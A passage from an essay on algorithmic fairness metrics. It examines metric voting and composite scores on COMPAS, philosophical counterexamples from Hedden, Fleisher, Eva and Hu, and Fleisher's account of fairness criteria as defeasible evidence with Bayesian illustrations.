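(For German credit, the paper reports a share of 34%, which would be nine "unfair" votes, but its table marks eleven.)

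The way of counting makes a difference on COMPAS, bank marketing and German credit, where someone would most want a vote to decide. It makes no difference on four other datasets.

In the COMPAS vote, the true positive rate gap was -0.273 and the false negative rate gap was 0.273. These differ only in sign because the two rates always add up to one, yet both count as votes. Voting by cluster doesn't prevent this double counting. The average odds difference was -0.252 and the version with absolute values was 0.252, but they belong to different clusters, so the same disparity still counts as two "unfair" votes. It would be reasonable to merge those two clusters, which would turn the 2–2 tie into 2–1 for "fair". But it would also be reasonable to merge the two "fair" clusters, which Majumder and colleagues both named "misclassification", and that would make it 2–1 for "unfair".

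Voting can also favor a repair that improves some metrics while worsening another. Majumder and colleagues tried reweighing, which weights training examples so that group and outcome are no longer linked. On COMPAS, the gap in true positive rates went from -0.273 to -0.004, and the gap in false positive rates went from -0.186 to -0.014. But the gap in false discovery rates, the share of positive predictions that are wrong, grew from 0.04 to 0.138. After reweighing, the model passed on error rates, which it had failed before, but failed on predictive parity, which it had passed.

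If we apply the same cut-offs to the published medians, the vote moves from 14–12 for "unfair" to 17–9 for "fair", largely because AIF360 has many more metrics for selection and error rates than for predictive values. That imbalance comes from which functions programmers happened to write, not from anything about COMPAS or its defendants. If each cluster had one vote, the reweighed model would be judged unfair by 3–2, with two ties.

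### When a majority is good evidence

A majority vote can be trusted under conditions that the Marquis de Condorcet worked out in the eighteenth century. The voters must be answering the same question, each must be right more often than not, and their mistakes must be independent. If three independent witnesses are each right 70% of the time, their majority is right 78% of the time. If two of them repeat the third, the majority is right only 70% of the time.

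Fairness metrics do not meet these conditions. Many of them are calculated from the same four counts, so their errors are linked, and one mislabeled group of records can distort them all. They also answer different questions. Finding that a flag is equally reliable in both groups gives no reason to doubt that people with valid claims in one group face more investigations. It is also not obvious which metrics should be counted in a vote. *Critical appraisal of fairness metrics for artificial intelligence-based clinical prediction models* advises against using some published metrics, such as unsupervised ranking fairness, until researchers have tested them further.

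Even a unanimous vote among metrics can be misleading. Hinnefeld, Cooman and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating Fairness Metrics in the Presence of Dataset Bias*, added known biases to data on about 130,000 US citizens and tested whether six metrics could detect them. The outcome was whether a person was likely to sign up for a state agency's services, which was true of 12% of Black people and 54% of white people. To create label bias, they set the score threshold for a positive label at 0.7 for Black people and 0.3 for white people. To create sample bias, they kept most of the high-scoring white people, few of the low-scoring ones, and every Black person.

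All six metrics indicated significant bias on the data with no added bias. When Hinnefeld and colleagues added severe label bias, most of the metrics hardly changed. In a second version of the experiment, they used only white people and assigned race at random, which made the base rates equal. All six metrics then correctly showed the least bias on the data with none added. The difference in base rates had therefore caused all six to indicate bias in the first version. A majority vote can't settle whether that was a false alarm, because the answer depends on whether the original scores, which came from another model, were already biased.

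### Weights and composite scores

A weighted score lets important metrics count for more than others, but the weights also determine how far a small gap on one metric can offset a large gap on another. The benefit model has a gap of 0.15 in false positive rates and no gap in true positive rates or predictive parity. If the false positive gap has weight w and the other two share the rest, the weighted average is 0.15 × w. With a cut-off of 0.1, the model passes whenever w is below two-thirds. Equal weights give a score of 0.05, so the model passes easily even though people with valid claims in group A are four times as likely to face an investigation.

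India has built composite scores into an official standard. Agarwal, Kumar and Nene (2025), in *Enhancements for Developing a Comprehensive AI Fairness Assessment Standard*, describe the one published by the Telecommunication Engineering Centre, part of the country's telecommunications department. It asks assessors to judge the risk of bias, choose metrics and cut-offs for the particular use, and then test. It also has a Bias Index for each protected attribute, such as race or sex, and a Fairness Score for the whole system. *A Blended Likelihood Approach for Achieving Fairness Using Naive Bayes* (2026) gives the formula:

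Bias Index = √(average of (metric − its ideal value)²)

A model counts as unbiased if its Bias Index is at most 0.1. For the benefit model, the index based on the false positive and true positive gaps is √((0.15² + 0²)/2), or 0.106, so the model fails. Adding the false negative gap provides no new information, because that gap is zero whenever the true positive gap is zero. But adding it lowers the index to √(0.15²/3), or 0.087, so the model passes.

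The Fairness Score is one minus the same root-mean-square average, taken over the Bias Indexes of all the attributes, and 0.9 or more counts as fair. Suppose a system has a Bias Index of 0.18 for race and zero for sex, age and disability. Its Fairness Score is 1 − √(0.18²/4), or 0.91, so it would be labeled fair overall while failing on race. People would still see the problem if they also checked the Bias Index for each attribute.

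*KAISEN* (2026), which presents a tool for auditing clinical risk models, avoids a combined score for this reason. In its tests on synthetic data, the method that improved calibration more was less reliable for fairness, which a single score would have hidden. Averaging over repeated runs also made one calibration method look slightly harmful, when its effect was close to zero and the variation between runs was several times larger than the effect.

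Composite scores for recommender systems combine fairness with relevance (how well the recommendations suit the user). *Robustness Analysis of Pareto-based Joint Evaluation of Fairness and Relevance* (2026) compared plain averages of the two with a score based on the best trade-offs available. It checked both against simple counts, such as the number of different items recommended. The composites were least stable when fairness and relevance tended to conflict, which is when people want a composite. In those cases, their correlations with the counts varied in strength and even in sign.

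The best argument for weighting comes from *Aggregating Concepts of Fairness and Accuracy in Prediction Algorithms*. Suppose each metric had an evaluator who cared only about that metric, and all the evaluators were indifferent between two gambles over how the model will turn out. It seems that someone who cares about all the metrics should be indifferent too. If so, a theorem by the economist John Harsanyi implies that a model's overall value must be a weighted sum of its values on the separate metrics.

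One objection is that two gambles can look equal to every evaluator when only one of them risks making both error-rate gaps large at once. Suppose a coin toss makes both gaps large or both small in the first gamble, but only decides which gap is large in the second. Each evaluator sees a 50% risk either way, but an agency might well want to avoid the case where both gaps are large for the same people. In reply to a similar worry, the paper argues that the evaluators are imaginary, so how we treat them affects nobody's welfare. That doesn't help the agency, which is concerned about the people being scored. The paper also allows extra terms that depend on several metrics at once, which would handle the example. But with enough such terms, almost any way of judging models counts as a weighted sum, so the theorem rules out very little.

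COMPAS scored highest in the paper when all the weight was on equal opportunity, an odd result that came from the formula for turning a gap into a value. The formula divides one by the gap, which gave 6.90, compared with 2.18 for the better of two accuracy measures. Taking the logarithm of 6.90 reduces the value to 1.93. COMPAS then scores highest when all the weight is on accuracy, even though the data and predictions are the same.

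The paper leaves both the weights and this formula to moral and political debate. An agency that used a weighted score to clear the benefit model would need a reason, independent of the score, for giving wrongly flagged people less than two-thirds of the weight.

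## Does fairness require any one of these criteria?

If fairness required one particular criterion, a model that failed it would be unfair however well it did on the others, and there would be no need to combine the metrics by votes or weights. Such a criterion is called a necessary condition, and finding one clearly fair model that fails it is enough to show that it isn't necessary. A criterion could also be a sufficient condition, meaning that every model that passes it is fair. A single unfair model that passes would disprove this.

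### People, coins and rooms

Hedden (2021), in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*, uses coins for his counterexample because people disagree about whether real models are fair. Each person is randomly given a biased coin and randomly assigned to room A or room B. Each coin has a label giving its true chance of landing heads. An algorithm uses the number on the label as its score and predicts heads if the score is above 0.5. It ignores the rooms, and no other method can be expected to predict as well.

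In room A, 12 people have coins labeled 0.75 and 8 have coins labeled 0.125. In room B, 10 people have coins labeled 0.6 and 10 have coins labeled 0.4. Suppose the coins land heads in exactly the proportions on their labels. Then 10 of the 20 people in each room get heads, so the base rates are equal.

| Metric | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| False positive rate | 3/10 | 4/10 |
| False negative rate | 1/10 | 4/10 |
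| Share of heads predictions that are correct | 9/12 | 6/10 |
| Share of tails predictions that are correct | 7/8 | 6/10 |
| Share of all predictions that are wrong | 4/20 | 8/20 |
| Share of people predicted heads | 12/20 | 10/20 |
| Average score of heads people | 0.6875 | 0.52 |
| Average score of tails people | 0.3125 | 0.48 |

Hedden considers eleven criteria, and the algorithm fails ten of them, including demographic parity, equalized odds and predictive parity. It satisfies only the strict form of calibration by group, where each score equals the share of people given that score who have the outcome. The ten failures occur because Room A's coins are further from 0.5 and so easier to predict, which is the cause Corbett-Davies and Goel described. The impossibility theorems can't explain the failures, because the base rates are equal.

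The algorithm treats nobody worse because of the room they are in, so Hedden concludes that none of the ten criteria is necessary for fairness. One might object that nothing can be unfair when nothing depends on the predictions. Hedden replies that even if we attached payoffs to the predictions, the algorithm still wouldn't treat anyone differently because of their room.

His conclusion covers only unfairness to a person because of their group, and only in predictions, not in the decisions people base on them. He accepts that failing one of the ten criteria can be a sign that something else is wrong. He also says only that calibration *may* be necessary for fairness. The example barely tests calibration, because nobody in room A has the same score as anybody in room B.

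### Are people like coins?

Hertweck, Viganò, Heitz and Loi accept Hedden's logic in their reply but doubt that it applies to machine learning (summarized in Hertweck 2023, *People are not coins*). Someone can learn a coin's bias by tossing that coin many times, but a model has to predict what a defendant will do from what other people did. The criteria could still be necessary for predictions of that kind.

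Fleisher, in *Algorithmic Fairness Criteria as Evidence*, repairs the example. Suppose a factory makes the coins in batches that each share the same bias. Someone labels each coin using past tosses of other coins from its batch, so the predictions depend on data about other coins, as a model's predictions depend on data about other people. Suppose also that the predictions decide who gets a scarce good that society has chosen to distribute by lottery. All the numbers can stay the same, and the procedure still seems fair. This answers the objection, because the difference that Hertweck and her co-authors identified does not affect the result.

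A bigger difference is that chance decides who goes into which room, while race affects people's circumstances and behavior and has been a basis for oppression, as Hedden points out. He offers a second version in which real people have features that partly result from injustice, and chance then assigns them to rooms. The algorithm still doesn't treat anyone unfairly on the basis of their room. But this version compares the rooms rather than the groups that suffered the injustice, so someone could still claim that fairness requires equal error rates between races or sexes, even if it doesn't between rooms. Refuting that claim takes examples with real social groups.

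### Against equal false positive rates

*Fairness in machine learning* (Long, 2020) gives the example of a caving trip for men and women. The caves are dangerous for anyone over six feet tall, so the organizers have to exclude those people, but they know only the length of each person's stride. A stride of 160 goes with the same chance of being too tall, say 80%, for both sexes. The organizers exclude everyone with a stride of 160 or more. Among people who would have fit, they exclude 20 of 100 women and 40 of 80 men, so the false positive rate is 20% for women and 50% for men.

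The procedure doesn't overestimate men's height. To equalize the rates, the organizers would have to exclude some women while admitting men with the same stride length, although these men and women are equally likely to be too tall. In Long's view, a fair procedure sets thresholds that give proper weight to each person's interest in avoiding a wrong decision. Equal false positive rates don't show whether a procedure does this.

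Long overstates his case when he says that, with a calibrated score and a single threshold, the group with the higher base rate always has the higher false positive rate. Suppose 50 people in a group of 100 score 0.9 and the other 50 score 0.1. The base rate is 50%, and a threshold of 0.5 wrongly flags 5 of the 50 people without the outcome, or 10%. In another group of 100, 25 people score 0.6 and 75 score 1/15. The base rate is 20%, but the same threshold wrongly flags 10 of the 80 people without the outcome, or 12.5%. So the direction of the gap depends on how risk is spread within each group. Better data can also narrow a gap without any change to the threshold. Long's main point still holds, because closing the gap with the existing scores would mean treating people with equal risk differently.

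Cases where being flagged benefits a person also support the argument. Long imagines officials using COMPAS to give money to people at high risk of rearrest. Equal false positive rates would then require a much higher threshold for Black defendants, making it harder for them to get the money.

Fleisher quotes a similar case from Castro, in *Just Machines*. A court has a limited number of vouchers for free anger-management counseling and wants to give them to defendants likely to commit violent offenses while on bail. Men are much more likely to do so than women. The scores are calibrated by sex, and the false positive rate is higher for men. Fleisher considers this perfectly fair, and it is hard to disagree, since a false positive here means a man gets free counseling he didn't need. The COMPAS data have the same kind of gap, but a false positive in that setting can lead to jail.

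A gap in false positive rates therefore doesn't show who is worse off unless we know what happens to people after they are flagged. When the flag brings help, the more natural complaint is about false negatives, such as a woman who would have benefited from counseling but got no voucher because the model missed her.

Castro also argues that equal false positive rates are not sufficient for fairness. Designers could make the rates match by lowering the threshold for calling women high risk, but Castro objects that this puts a "burden on certain women to make up for the bad behavior of men".

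### A hiring committee with equal error rates

The best case for equal error rates comes from ordinary hiring. In *Post Hoc Interventions and Machine Bias*, Lippert-Rasmussen imagines 500 men and 500 women applying for a job. Past discrimination has kept women from getting the necessary experience, so 180 of the men but only 20 of the women are qualified. A committee reviews the applications without regard to sex and correctly judges 90% of the qualified applicants and 90% of the unqualified ones.

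| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified, and judged qualified | 162 of 180 | 18 of 20 |
| Unqualified, but judged qualified | 32 of 320 | 48 of 480 |
| Share of "qualified" verdicts that are correct | 162 of 194 (84%) | 18 of 66 (27%) |

Both error rates are 10% for each sex, but a "qualified" verdict is three times as likely to be correct for a man as for a woman. Researchers often test for bias in hiring by sending out identical applications under male and female names. They would find no bias here, and Lippert-Rasmussen thinks most people would agree with them. If fairness required a verdict to be equally reliable for both sexes, the men would have a complaint. They might still have one if the committee gave every man five extra points, as long as its verdicts on men remained more reliable, which seems absurd.

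Lippert-Rasmussen sees no good reason to apply a different standard in court. If unequal reliability isn't unfair in hiring, it isn't necessarily unfair in risk scores either. He therefore tentatively suggests that we should be open to adjusting scores like those of COMPAS to equalize error rates, even if that makes them less well calibrated.

Strictly, the example tests predictive parity, because the committee gives yes-or-no verdicts. Hedden also denies that predictive parity is necessary. The example becomes a problem for calibration if the committee has to state probabilities. To be calibrated, it would have to give a man it judged qualified an 84% chance of being qualified and a woman with an equally good application a 27% chance, marking her down because she is a woman.

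Hedden discusses the same conflict in a version of his example without labels. All we know is that coins in room A land heads 10% of the time and coins in room B 30% of the time. The only way to be calibrated is to score people by their room. If fairness can't require both calibration and ignoring group membership, he is inclined to give up the requirement to ignore group membership.

Medicine offers some support for that choice. According to *Designing equitable algorithms*, leaving race and ethnicity out of a model of diabetes risk would deny screening to nearly 14% of Asian patients who could expect to benefit from it. About 9% of white patients would be screened even though they could expect more harm than good from it. Using race here gives patients more suitable care, whereas using sex in the hiring example would penalize women for earlier discrimination. So calibration by group is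 hard to defend as a requirement for every use, even if it is a good rule for medical screening.

### Can a fair system be miscalibrated?

Fleisher offers a more direct counterexample. A city has to decide which houses need lead paint removed, and Black homeowners are more likely to have lead paint. Children could be poisoned if the city misses a house, and removing the paint is fairly cheap, so the city's system gives every house the maximum score of 10. Black-owned homes with a score of 10 then have lead paint more often than white-owned homes with the same score, so the system fails calibration by group. But every homeowner gets the same help, and nobody has a reasonable complaint.

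This system passes demographic parity and equalized odds, because it flags every house. Hedden's coin algorithm has the opposite results, and both seem fair.

A defender of calibration could say that the 10 is a decision, since the city could have used a calibrated score with a very low threshold and treated the same houses. This reply fits Hedden's distinction between predictions and decisions, but it limits what calibration can test. A score may already account for how harmful different mistakes would be, in which case miscalibration by group need not be unfair. An auditor has to find out what the score is meant to represent before treating miscalibration as a fault.

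In Fleisher's other, more controversial example, a college designs its admissions score to increase diversity and redress past injustice. As a result, white students graduate more often than Black students with the same score. Fleisher considers this fair, but acknowledges that not everyone accepts affirmative action.

Calibration isn't sufficient for fairness either, as the example of the bank that scores applicants only by zip code showed. Fleisher describes a version by the philosopher Benjamin Eva in which the bank does this to keep out Black applicants. This is a form of redlining, the practice of denying Black people loans by refusing to lend in their neighborhoods. The scores would be the same if the bank had chosen zip codes out of laziness, so no metric calculated from scores and outcomes could reveal its motive.

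### Base rate tracking

Eva proposed another criterion in 2022, called base rate tracking. Eva (2024), in *Individual Fairness, Base Rate Tracking and the Lipschitz Condition*, explains the idea behind it: a model may treat groups differently only as far as the groups really differ. The gap between their average scores must equal the gap between their base rates:

average score in A − average score in B = base rate in A − base rate in B

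The criterion rules out score gaps that are too small as well as too large. If women reoffended much less often than men but got similar scores, Eva would call that manifestly unfair.

Eva's 2022 paper also argued that calibration isn't necessary, using an example that Hu (2024), in *Does calibration mean what they say it means*, reproduces. An algorithm predicts drivers' risk from their credit scores alone. Converted to percentages, the figures are:

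| Driver | Credit score | True risk | Risk score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Young | Good | 3.75% | 5% |
| Young | Bad | 3.75% | 10% |
| Old | Good | 2.5% | 5% |
| Old | Bad | 5% | 10% |

Among drivers who score 5%, the young are riskier than the old, while among those who score 10%, the old are riskier. The algorithm therefore fails calibration by age. But if the four groups are the same size, both age groups have an average risk of 3.75% and an average score of 7.5%, so the algorithm passes base rate tracking. Eva considers the algorithm fair to both age groups because neither group does better overall.

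Hu objects that an old driver with good credit gets the same score as a riskier young driver, and that giving old drivers with bad credit a better deal than they should get does little to make up for this. Hu also points out that credit scores don't predict risk among young drivers, so the algorithm divides them for no reason. This objection seems right. Eva's example works only if favoring some members of a group can cancel out unfairness to others, and the average odds difference has the same weakness.

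Base rate tracking also has counterexamples. The lead-paint system fails it because its average scores are equal across groups even though the base rates differ. Fleisher also describes a credit model that fails it. The model overestimates the default risk of some Black applicants, but only those so far below the risk threshold that they all get loans anyway.

Base rate tracking also doesn't reliably catch redlining. Stewart, Eva and colleagues (2024), in *An Impossibility Theorem for Base Rate Tracking and Equalised Odds*, prove that any score that is calibrated in the strict sense also satisfies base rate tracking. Each group's average score then equals its base rate, so the difference between two groups' average scores equals the difference between their base rates. The bank therefore passes if its zip-code scores are calibrated in this sense.

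The main theorem in the same paper shows that base rate tracking doesn't avoid the conflict with equalized odds, which the paper defines by average scores. Let x be the average score of people without the outcome, and m the amount by which the average score of true cases falls short of 1. For a group with base rate p,

average score − p = x − p(x + m)

Base rate tracking requires the left side to be the same in both groups, and equalized odds requires the same of x and m. If both criteria hold, p must also be the same, unless x + m is zero, which means perfect prediction.

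Eva has also suggested comparing ratios instead of differences, which can give a different result. If two groups have average scores of 5/6 and 1/2 and base rates of 2/3 and 1/3, both averages exceed their base rates by 1/6, but the first is 1.25 times its base rate and the second is 1.5 times. Stewart and colleagues show that the ratio version conflicts with equalized odds in the same way.

### What does a score mean for one person?

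The usual argument for calibration is that it makes a score mean the same thing for everyone. Hellman (2020) makes this argument for equal predictive accuracy in *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness*, and Hedden makes a similar one for calibration. If a score of 7 corresponded to different risks for Black and white defendants, a judge would have to know a defendant's race to interpret it.

Hu objects that everyone belongs to many groups. In her example, an algorithm gives a score of 8 to people of two races, two ages and both sexes. It is calibrated by race and by age, and even by race and age combined, but not by sex. Emily is white, female and 20 years old. The table shows how often people with a score of 8 have the outcome in each group she belongs to, calculated from Hu's figures:

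| Emily considered as | Share with the outcome |
|---|---|
| A white person | 80% |
| A 20-year-old | 80% |
| A woman | 67.5% |
| A white woman | 65% |
| A white, 20-year-old woman | 70% |

Calibration by race doesn't settle which figure the judge should use. This is the reference class problem in probability theory. A person belongs to many classes with different rates, and it isn't clear which rate is hers. Anyone who says that Emily's 8 means the same as a Black man's 8 because the score is calibrated by race is assuming that race is the right class for both of them. Hu points out that nobody has argued for this assumption, and it is very unlikely to be true of everyone the algorithm scores.

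Requiring calibration within every possible group would solve the problem, but only a perfect model could meet that requirement. For any other model, we could define a group containing only the people it gets wrong. Researchers have developed methods to calibrate scores within many overlapping groups at once, which Hu thinks make predictions more accurate but don't solve the problem. If we had a general method for finding each person's right class, we could look up their risk directly and wouldn't need calibration to interpret the score.

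Defenders of calibration could make a weaker claim about groups, that an 8 means the same *on average* for Black and white people. Hu is right that this is much less valuable to the person being scored, but it still has a use. If scores aren't calibrated by race, a judge who knows a defendant's race can predict better by considering it, which gives the judge a reason to treat people with the same score differently. Calibration by race removes that reason, even though it doesn't reveal Emily's true risk. Hu allows that calibration may have other justifications, and that her argument need not trouble people who use it to look for problems.

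Her argument also applies to the other criteria, including base rate tracking, whenever someone uses a group's statistics to show that a particular member was treated fairly.

### Comparing matched people

If the trouble comes from comparing groups whose members differ, one could compare only similar people. In *Reconciling algorithmic fairness criteria*, Beigang (2023) applies versions of equalized odds and predictive parity to matched groups and argues that matching reduces the conflict between the two criteria. Matching means building datasets in which the groups have similar characteristics (Honenberger, Ola and colleagues, *Effects of Matching on Evaluation of Accuracy, Fairness, and Fairness Impossibility*).

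The benefit model shows how this can work. In group A, 500 people scored 0.8 and 500 scored 0.2. In group B, 200 scored 0.8, 50 scored 0.2 and 750 scored 0.04. Suppose that people with the same score are alike in every relevant way. We can then pair 200 people from each group who scored 0.8 and 50 from each who scored 0.2. The matched groups have the same base rate, 68%, and the model now passes everything:

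| | All of A | All of B | Matched A | Matched B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False positive rate | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| True positive rate | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| Share of flags that are correct | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |

This supports the department's defense that the model treats similar claims alike. But matching leaves out three-quarters of each group, including 60 of the 100 people in A whose valid claims the model flagged. Those 60 drop out because group B has no one left to match them with. Anyone who objects to how many people in A are needlessly investigated will think matching has removed the evidence.

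The result also depends on which characteristics the auditor matches. If the auditor of the redlining bank pairs Black and white applicants from the same zip code, their scores are identical and the bank passes. If the auditor pairs them by income and credit history instead, Black applicants from poor areas may have worse scores than white applicants with the same finances.

Fleisher raises three objections to Beigang's proposal. The proposal relies on idealized assumptions that real cases often don't meet. It still faces the counterexamples that show a criterion isn't sufficient for fairness. And it shares some of the difficulties of individual fairness, which also requires someone to decide who is similar to whom. Eva explains why that decision is hard to automate. A second model could pick the traits that best predict the outcome, but then we would need to know whether the second model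 was fair. Equally accurate models may also pick different traits.

### Is a model the right thing to call fair?

Narayanan (2025), in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, rejects the question all these examples try to answer. In his view, a model's statistics have at best a vague connection to what happens to people, and we should assess the whole institution that uses the model. He argues that even if ProPublica had found no racial gap in COMPAS, we could still object to locking people up for crimes they haven't committed, or to scores that defendants can't understand or challenge.

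Another of his examples is hiring software. Vendors advertise that their products passed bias audits, but as far as he knows, they have never let outsiders test whether the products can predict who will do a job well. One tool gave the same video interview a much higher score after testers digitally added a bookshelf to the background. A tool could make that mistake equally often for men and women and still pass every fairness metric. Employers also use such tools mostly for low-paid jobs, so the burden falls on poorer applicants, and metrics that cover one system at a time can't show this.

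Narayanan is right that passing fairness metrics doesn't make an institution just. Hedden agrees that a fair algorithm can be part of an unfair system, and says the best remedy may then be to change a law or a decision threshold rather than the algorithm. But the charge of a category error goes too far. Long points out that people who call a predictive tool unfair often mean that it is likely to lead to unfair decisions. That is a claim about what happens to people, and a model's error rates can help support it. Researchers haven't ignored the wider complaints, since the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy includes in the field's literature complaints that don't depend on comparing groups.

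The best answer to Narayanan is that metrics can be useful without defining fairness. He says that they are at best diagnostics, which can warn us that a system may be discriminatory. He also lists a few cases in which concerns about bias led to changes, such as Amazon scrapping a résumé screener that was biased by gender and British police revising a risk tool that flagged too many people from poorer neighborhoods. The health-cost algorithm that Obermeyer and colleagues studied is an even clearer case. The gap they found in patients' health led to a better label, and they didn't first have to settle which criterion fairness requires. The gap only had to be evidence of a problem, which is the role Fleisher gives to all these criteria.

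## When does one metric's result overrule another's?

Fleisher treats every fairness criterion as a source of evidence. On this *evidence account*, failing a criterion is a reason to think a model unfair, and passing it is a reason to think the model fair, but further information can defeat either reason. A criterion can therefore be useful even if it has counterexamples. Similarly, fingerprints on a murder weapon are evidence against a suspect, even though a murderer can wear gloves and someone can frame an innocent person with a stolen weapon.

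Treating metrics as evidence about fairness also makes conflicts between them less puzzling. Two criteria can't both be requirements of fairness if no useful model can satisfy them together. But investigators often deal with conflicting evidence, and they need to know which piece to discount.

### Two ways for evidence to lose its force

In an everyday example from Fleisher, Lisa's coat is on the rack, which is some evidence that she is in the office. Then a trustworthy colleague says she is out today. His statement is a *rebutting defeater*, which is stronger evidence for the opposite conclusion. The coat is still some evidence that she is in.

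Suppose we had learned instead that Lisa always keeps a spare coat at work. That would be an *undercutting defeater*, because it would show that the coat doesn't bear on whether she is in. It would give us no reason to think she is out, so we would be back where we were before we saw the coat.

Fleisher's example of undercutting is a credit score that people use to judge whether they could repay a loan. The score should carry the same information for Black and white users, so we would expect a fair score to be calibrated by group. If the groups repay at different rates, we would also expect a calibrated score to have unequal false positive rates. Because a fair score would produce this gap, the gap is not evidence of unfairness.

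Fleisher's example of rebutting is the use of COMPAS in pre-trial detention. He accepts that calibration by race is some evidence that the score is fair. But courts use the score to decide who stays in jail, and the gap in false positive rates means that Black defendants bear more of the harm of needless detention. He argues that this gap is the stronger evidence here and overrides the calibration result. A metric that flags bias can therefore overrule one that clears the model, as well as the reverse.

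To use the account, an auditor asks which moral principles matter for this use of the model and what she knows about its social setting. She then works out what results a fair model would give. If the actual results differ from these, the model may be unfair, or she may have misunderstood the setting.

Whether a defeater is undercutting or rebutting isn't always obvious. Fleisher discusses programs that deliberately favor a group to redress past injustice. In one passage, he says this purpose shows that a failed criterion was only apparent evidence of unfairness, which makes it an undercutting defeater. In another, he calls a similar case rebutting. Undercutting seems the better description, because the purpose explains the failure. The distinction matters to an agency defending a model, because showing that a gap was to be expected removes one reason for suspicion but doesn't give anyone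 a reason to trust the model.

### How much should a flag change our minds?

Fleisher doesn't use numbers, but he does assume that evidence supports a hypothesis more strongly the more probable the hypothesis makes it. Bayes' rule turns this idea into a calculation:

odds of unfairness after the result = odds before × P(result | unfair) / P(result | fair)

The fraction on the right is the likelihood ratio. A ratio of 1 means the result is equally likely whether the model is fair or unfair, so it shouldn't change anyone's mind. The table uses invented probabilities and starts from even odds, a 50% chance that the model is unfair.

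| Result | Probability if unfair | Probability if fair | Likelihood ratio | Chance of unfairness afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FPR gap that a fair model would rarely have | 0.8 | 0.1 | 8 | 0.89 |
| FPR gap that base rates make likely anyway | 0.8 | 0.7 | 1.14 | 0.53 |
| Fails calibration by group | 0.2 | 0.1 | 2 | 0.67 |
| Passes calibration by group | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.89 | 0.47 |

The first two rows may describe the same gap in the same model. Learning about the base rates raises the probability of a gap in a fair model from 0.1 to 0.7, which undercuts the finding by removing most of its weight as evidence of unfairness. Rebutting evidence leaves the ratio at 8 but separately favors fairness. If a second finding were independent of the gap and 20 times as likely in a fair model as in an unfair one, the odds of unfairness would fall to 8/20, or a 29% chance.

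The exact figures matter less than the starting point. With 0.8 in the first column, the chance of unfairness ends above 75% as long as a fair model would show such a gap less than about 27% of the time. But if earlier tests had left only a 10% chance of unfairness, the gap with a ratio of 8 would raise it to 47%, and the model would still be slightly more likely to be fair than unfair.

*Algorithmic fairness with monotone likelihood ratios* (Camp, 2025) proves that when base rates differ, a calibrated score must have unequal false positive rates if the groups' risk distributions meet a certain condition. Roughly, one group must become steadily more common, relative to the other, as the score rises. An auditor who already knows that the score is calibrated, that base rates differ and that the condition holds learns nothing about fairness from the mere existence of a gap in false positive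 rates.

The benefit model doesn't meet Camp's condition, since group A outnumbers group B by 2.5 to 1 among people who score 0.8 but by 10 to 1 among those who score 0.2. Its gap was still predictable, because it follows from the auditor's other figures whether or not the model is fair.

The size of a gap can be informative even when its existence isn't. For COMPAS, different base rates account for about 16 of the gap's 21 percentage points, so an auditor who accepts the recorded base rates should ask how likely a fair score would be to produce the other five.

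### Why passes are often weak evidence

In the table, failing calibration raises the chance that a model is unfair from 50% to 67%, while passing lowers it only to 47%. Passing changes the chance less because most models pass, whether they are fair or unfair. Fleisher notes, following the textbook by Barocas and colleagues, that models trained only for accuracy are often calibrated by group.

Several passes can add up as evidence of fairness, but only if they are independent. Suppose a fair model has an 80% chance of passing a test and an unfair model has a 40% chance, so each pass halves the odds that the model is unfair. If those odds start even, three independent passes would cut them to 1 to 8, an 11% chance. A false positive gap that is eight times as likely with an unfair model as with a fair one would then bring the chance back to 50%.

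Now suppose the three passes are the true positive rate gap, the false negative rate gap and the ratio of the two groups' true positive rates. The second result must match the first, and the third usually will. Together they count as about one pass, which leaves a 33% chance of unfairness, and the same flag raises it to 80%. Three passes and one failure look balanced in both cases, but here the failure should easily outweigh the passes.

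Better-chosen tests would help. Matsui Smola and Smola find that the comparisons that leave the least room for undetected differences between groups follow the directions in which the pooled data vary most. Using these comparisons is a sensible way to avoid redundant tests, but a direction in which the data vary a lot may have nothing to do with fairness, and a small difference that matters morally could remain undetected.

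### Does the COMPAS flag really win?

Fleisher's two main examples are harder to reconcile than they look. Recorded rates of rearrest differ between Black and white defendants, just as repayment rates differ between the groups of borrowers. If different base rates undercut the gap as evidence of bias in the borrowers' case, it is unclear why they don't do the same in the defendants' case.

Part of the answer is that Fleisher tests a different hypothesis in each case. For borrowers, he takes repayment rates as given and asks whether the score is fair. For defendants, he asks whether the criminal justice system, including the score, is working fairly. He argues that the groups would have similar rearrest rates in a just society, so a fair score could satisfy both criteria. The false positive gap is a sign that something in the system is unjust, perhaps unequal economic opportunity, biased policing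 or both.

This makes the argument consistent, but weaker as a criticism of COMPAS. The gap would be evidence of injustice somewhere in the system, but COMPAS might have added nothing to it. An auditor who had already considered the difference in rearrest rates would also learn little more from the gap, because it follows from that difference. Fleisher rejects separating a model's own bias from the injustice around it, because whether any system is unfair depends on the society people use it in. That is a good reason to care about both, but a county deciding whether to replace its software or change its policing needs to know which one is causing the problem.

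Another difficulty is that Fleisher bases the strength of the evidence partly on moral importance. He says that in detention decisions, the concerns behind equal false positive rates matter much more than those behind calibration. But the seriousness of a harm doesn't make evidence of it more reliable. A smoke alarm is no more accurate in a hospital than in a garden shed, though people should leave the hospital on weaker evidence because more is at stake.

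### Evidence for belief and reasons for action

In *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness*, law professor Deborah Hellman separates these questions. In one example, a mother finds a bat in her house. The doctor thinks it very unlikely that her baby has rabies, but recommends shots anyway because untreated rabies is fatal. In another, a juror is 75% sure that John punched Bill. She should find John liable in a civil case but acquit him in a criminal one. Her belief is the same in both trials, but wrongly convicting him would be much worse than wrongly finding him liable.

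Hellman uses this distinction to sort the fairness metrics. Predictive parity concerns what to believe about a person with a given score, while error rates concern what to do, because they show which mistakes the model makes and who suffers from them. Fairness is usually about how we treat people, so she considers predictive parity poorly suited to measuring it.

Hellman's division is too sharp. A juror who acts on a 75% belief will act wrongly if the true figure is 50%, and if the juror's estimates are too high only for Black defendants, those defendants will suffer for it. Hellman partly allows for this. She imagines an exam that measures men's knowledge less accurately than women's, and says we can't tell whether it is unfair to men until we know whether it gives them grades that are too high or too low.

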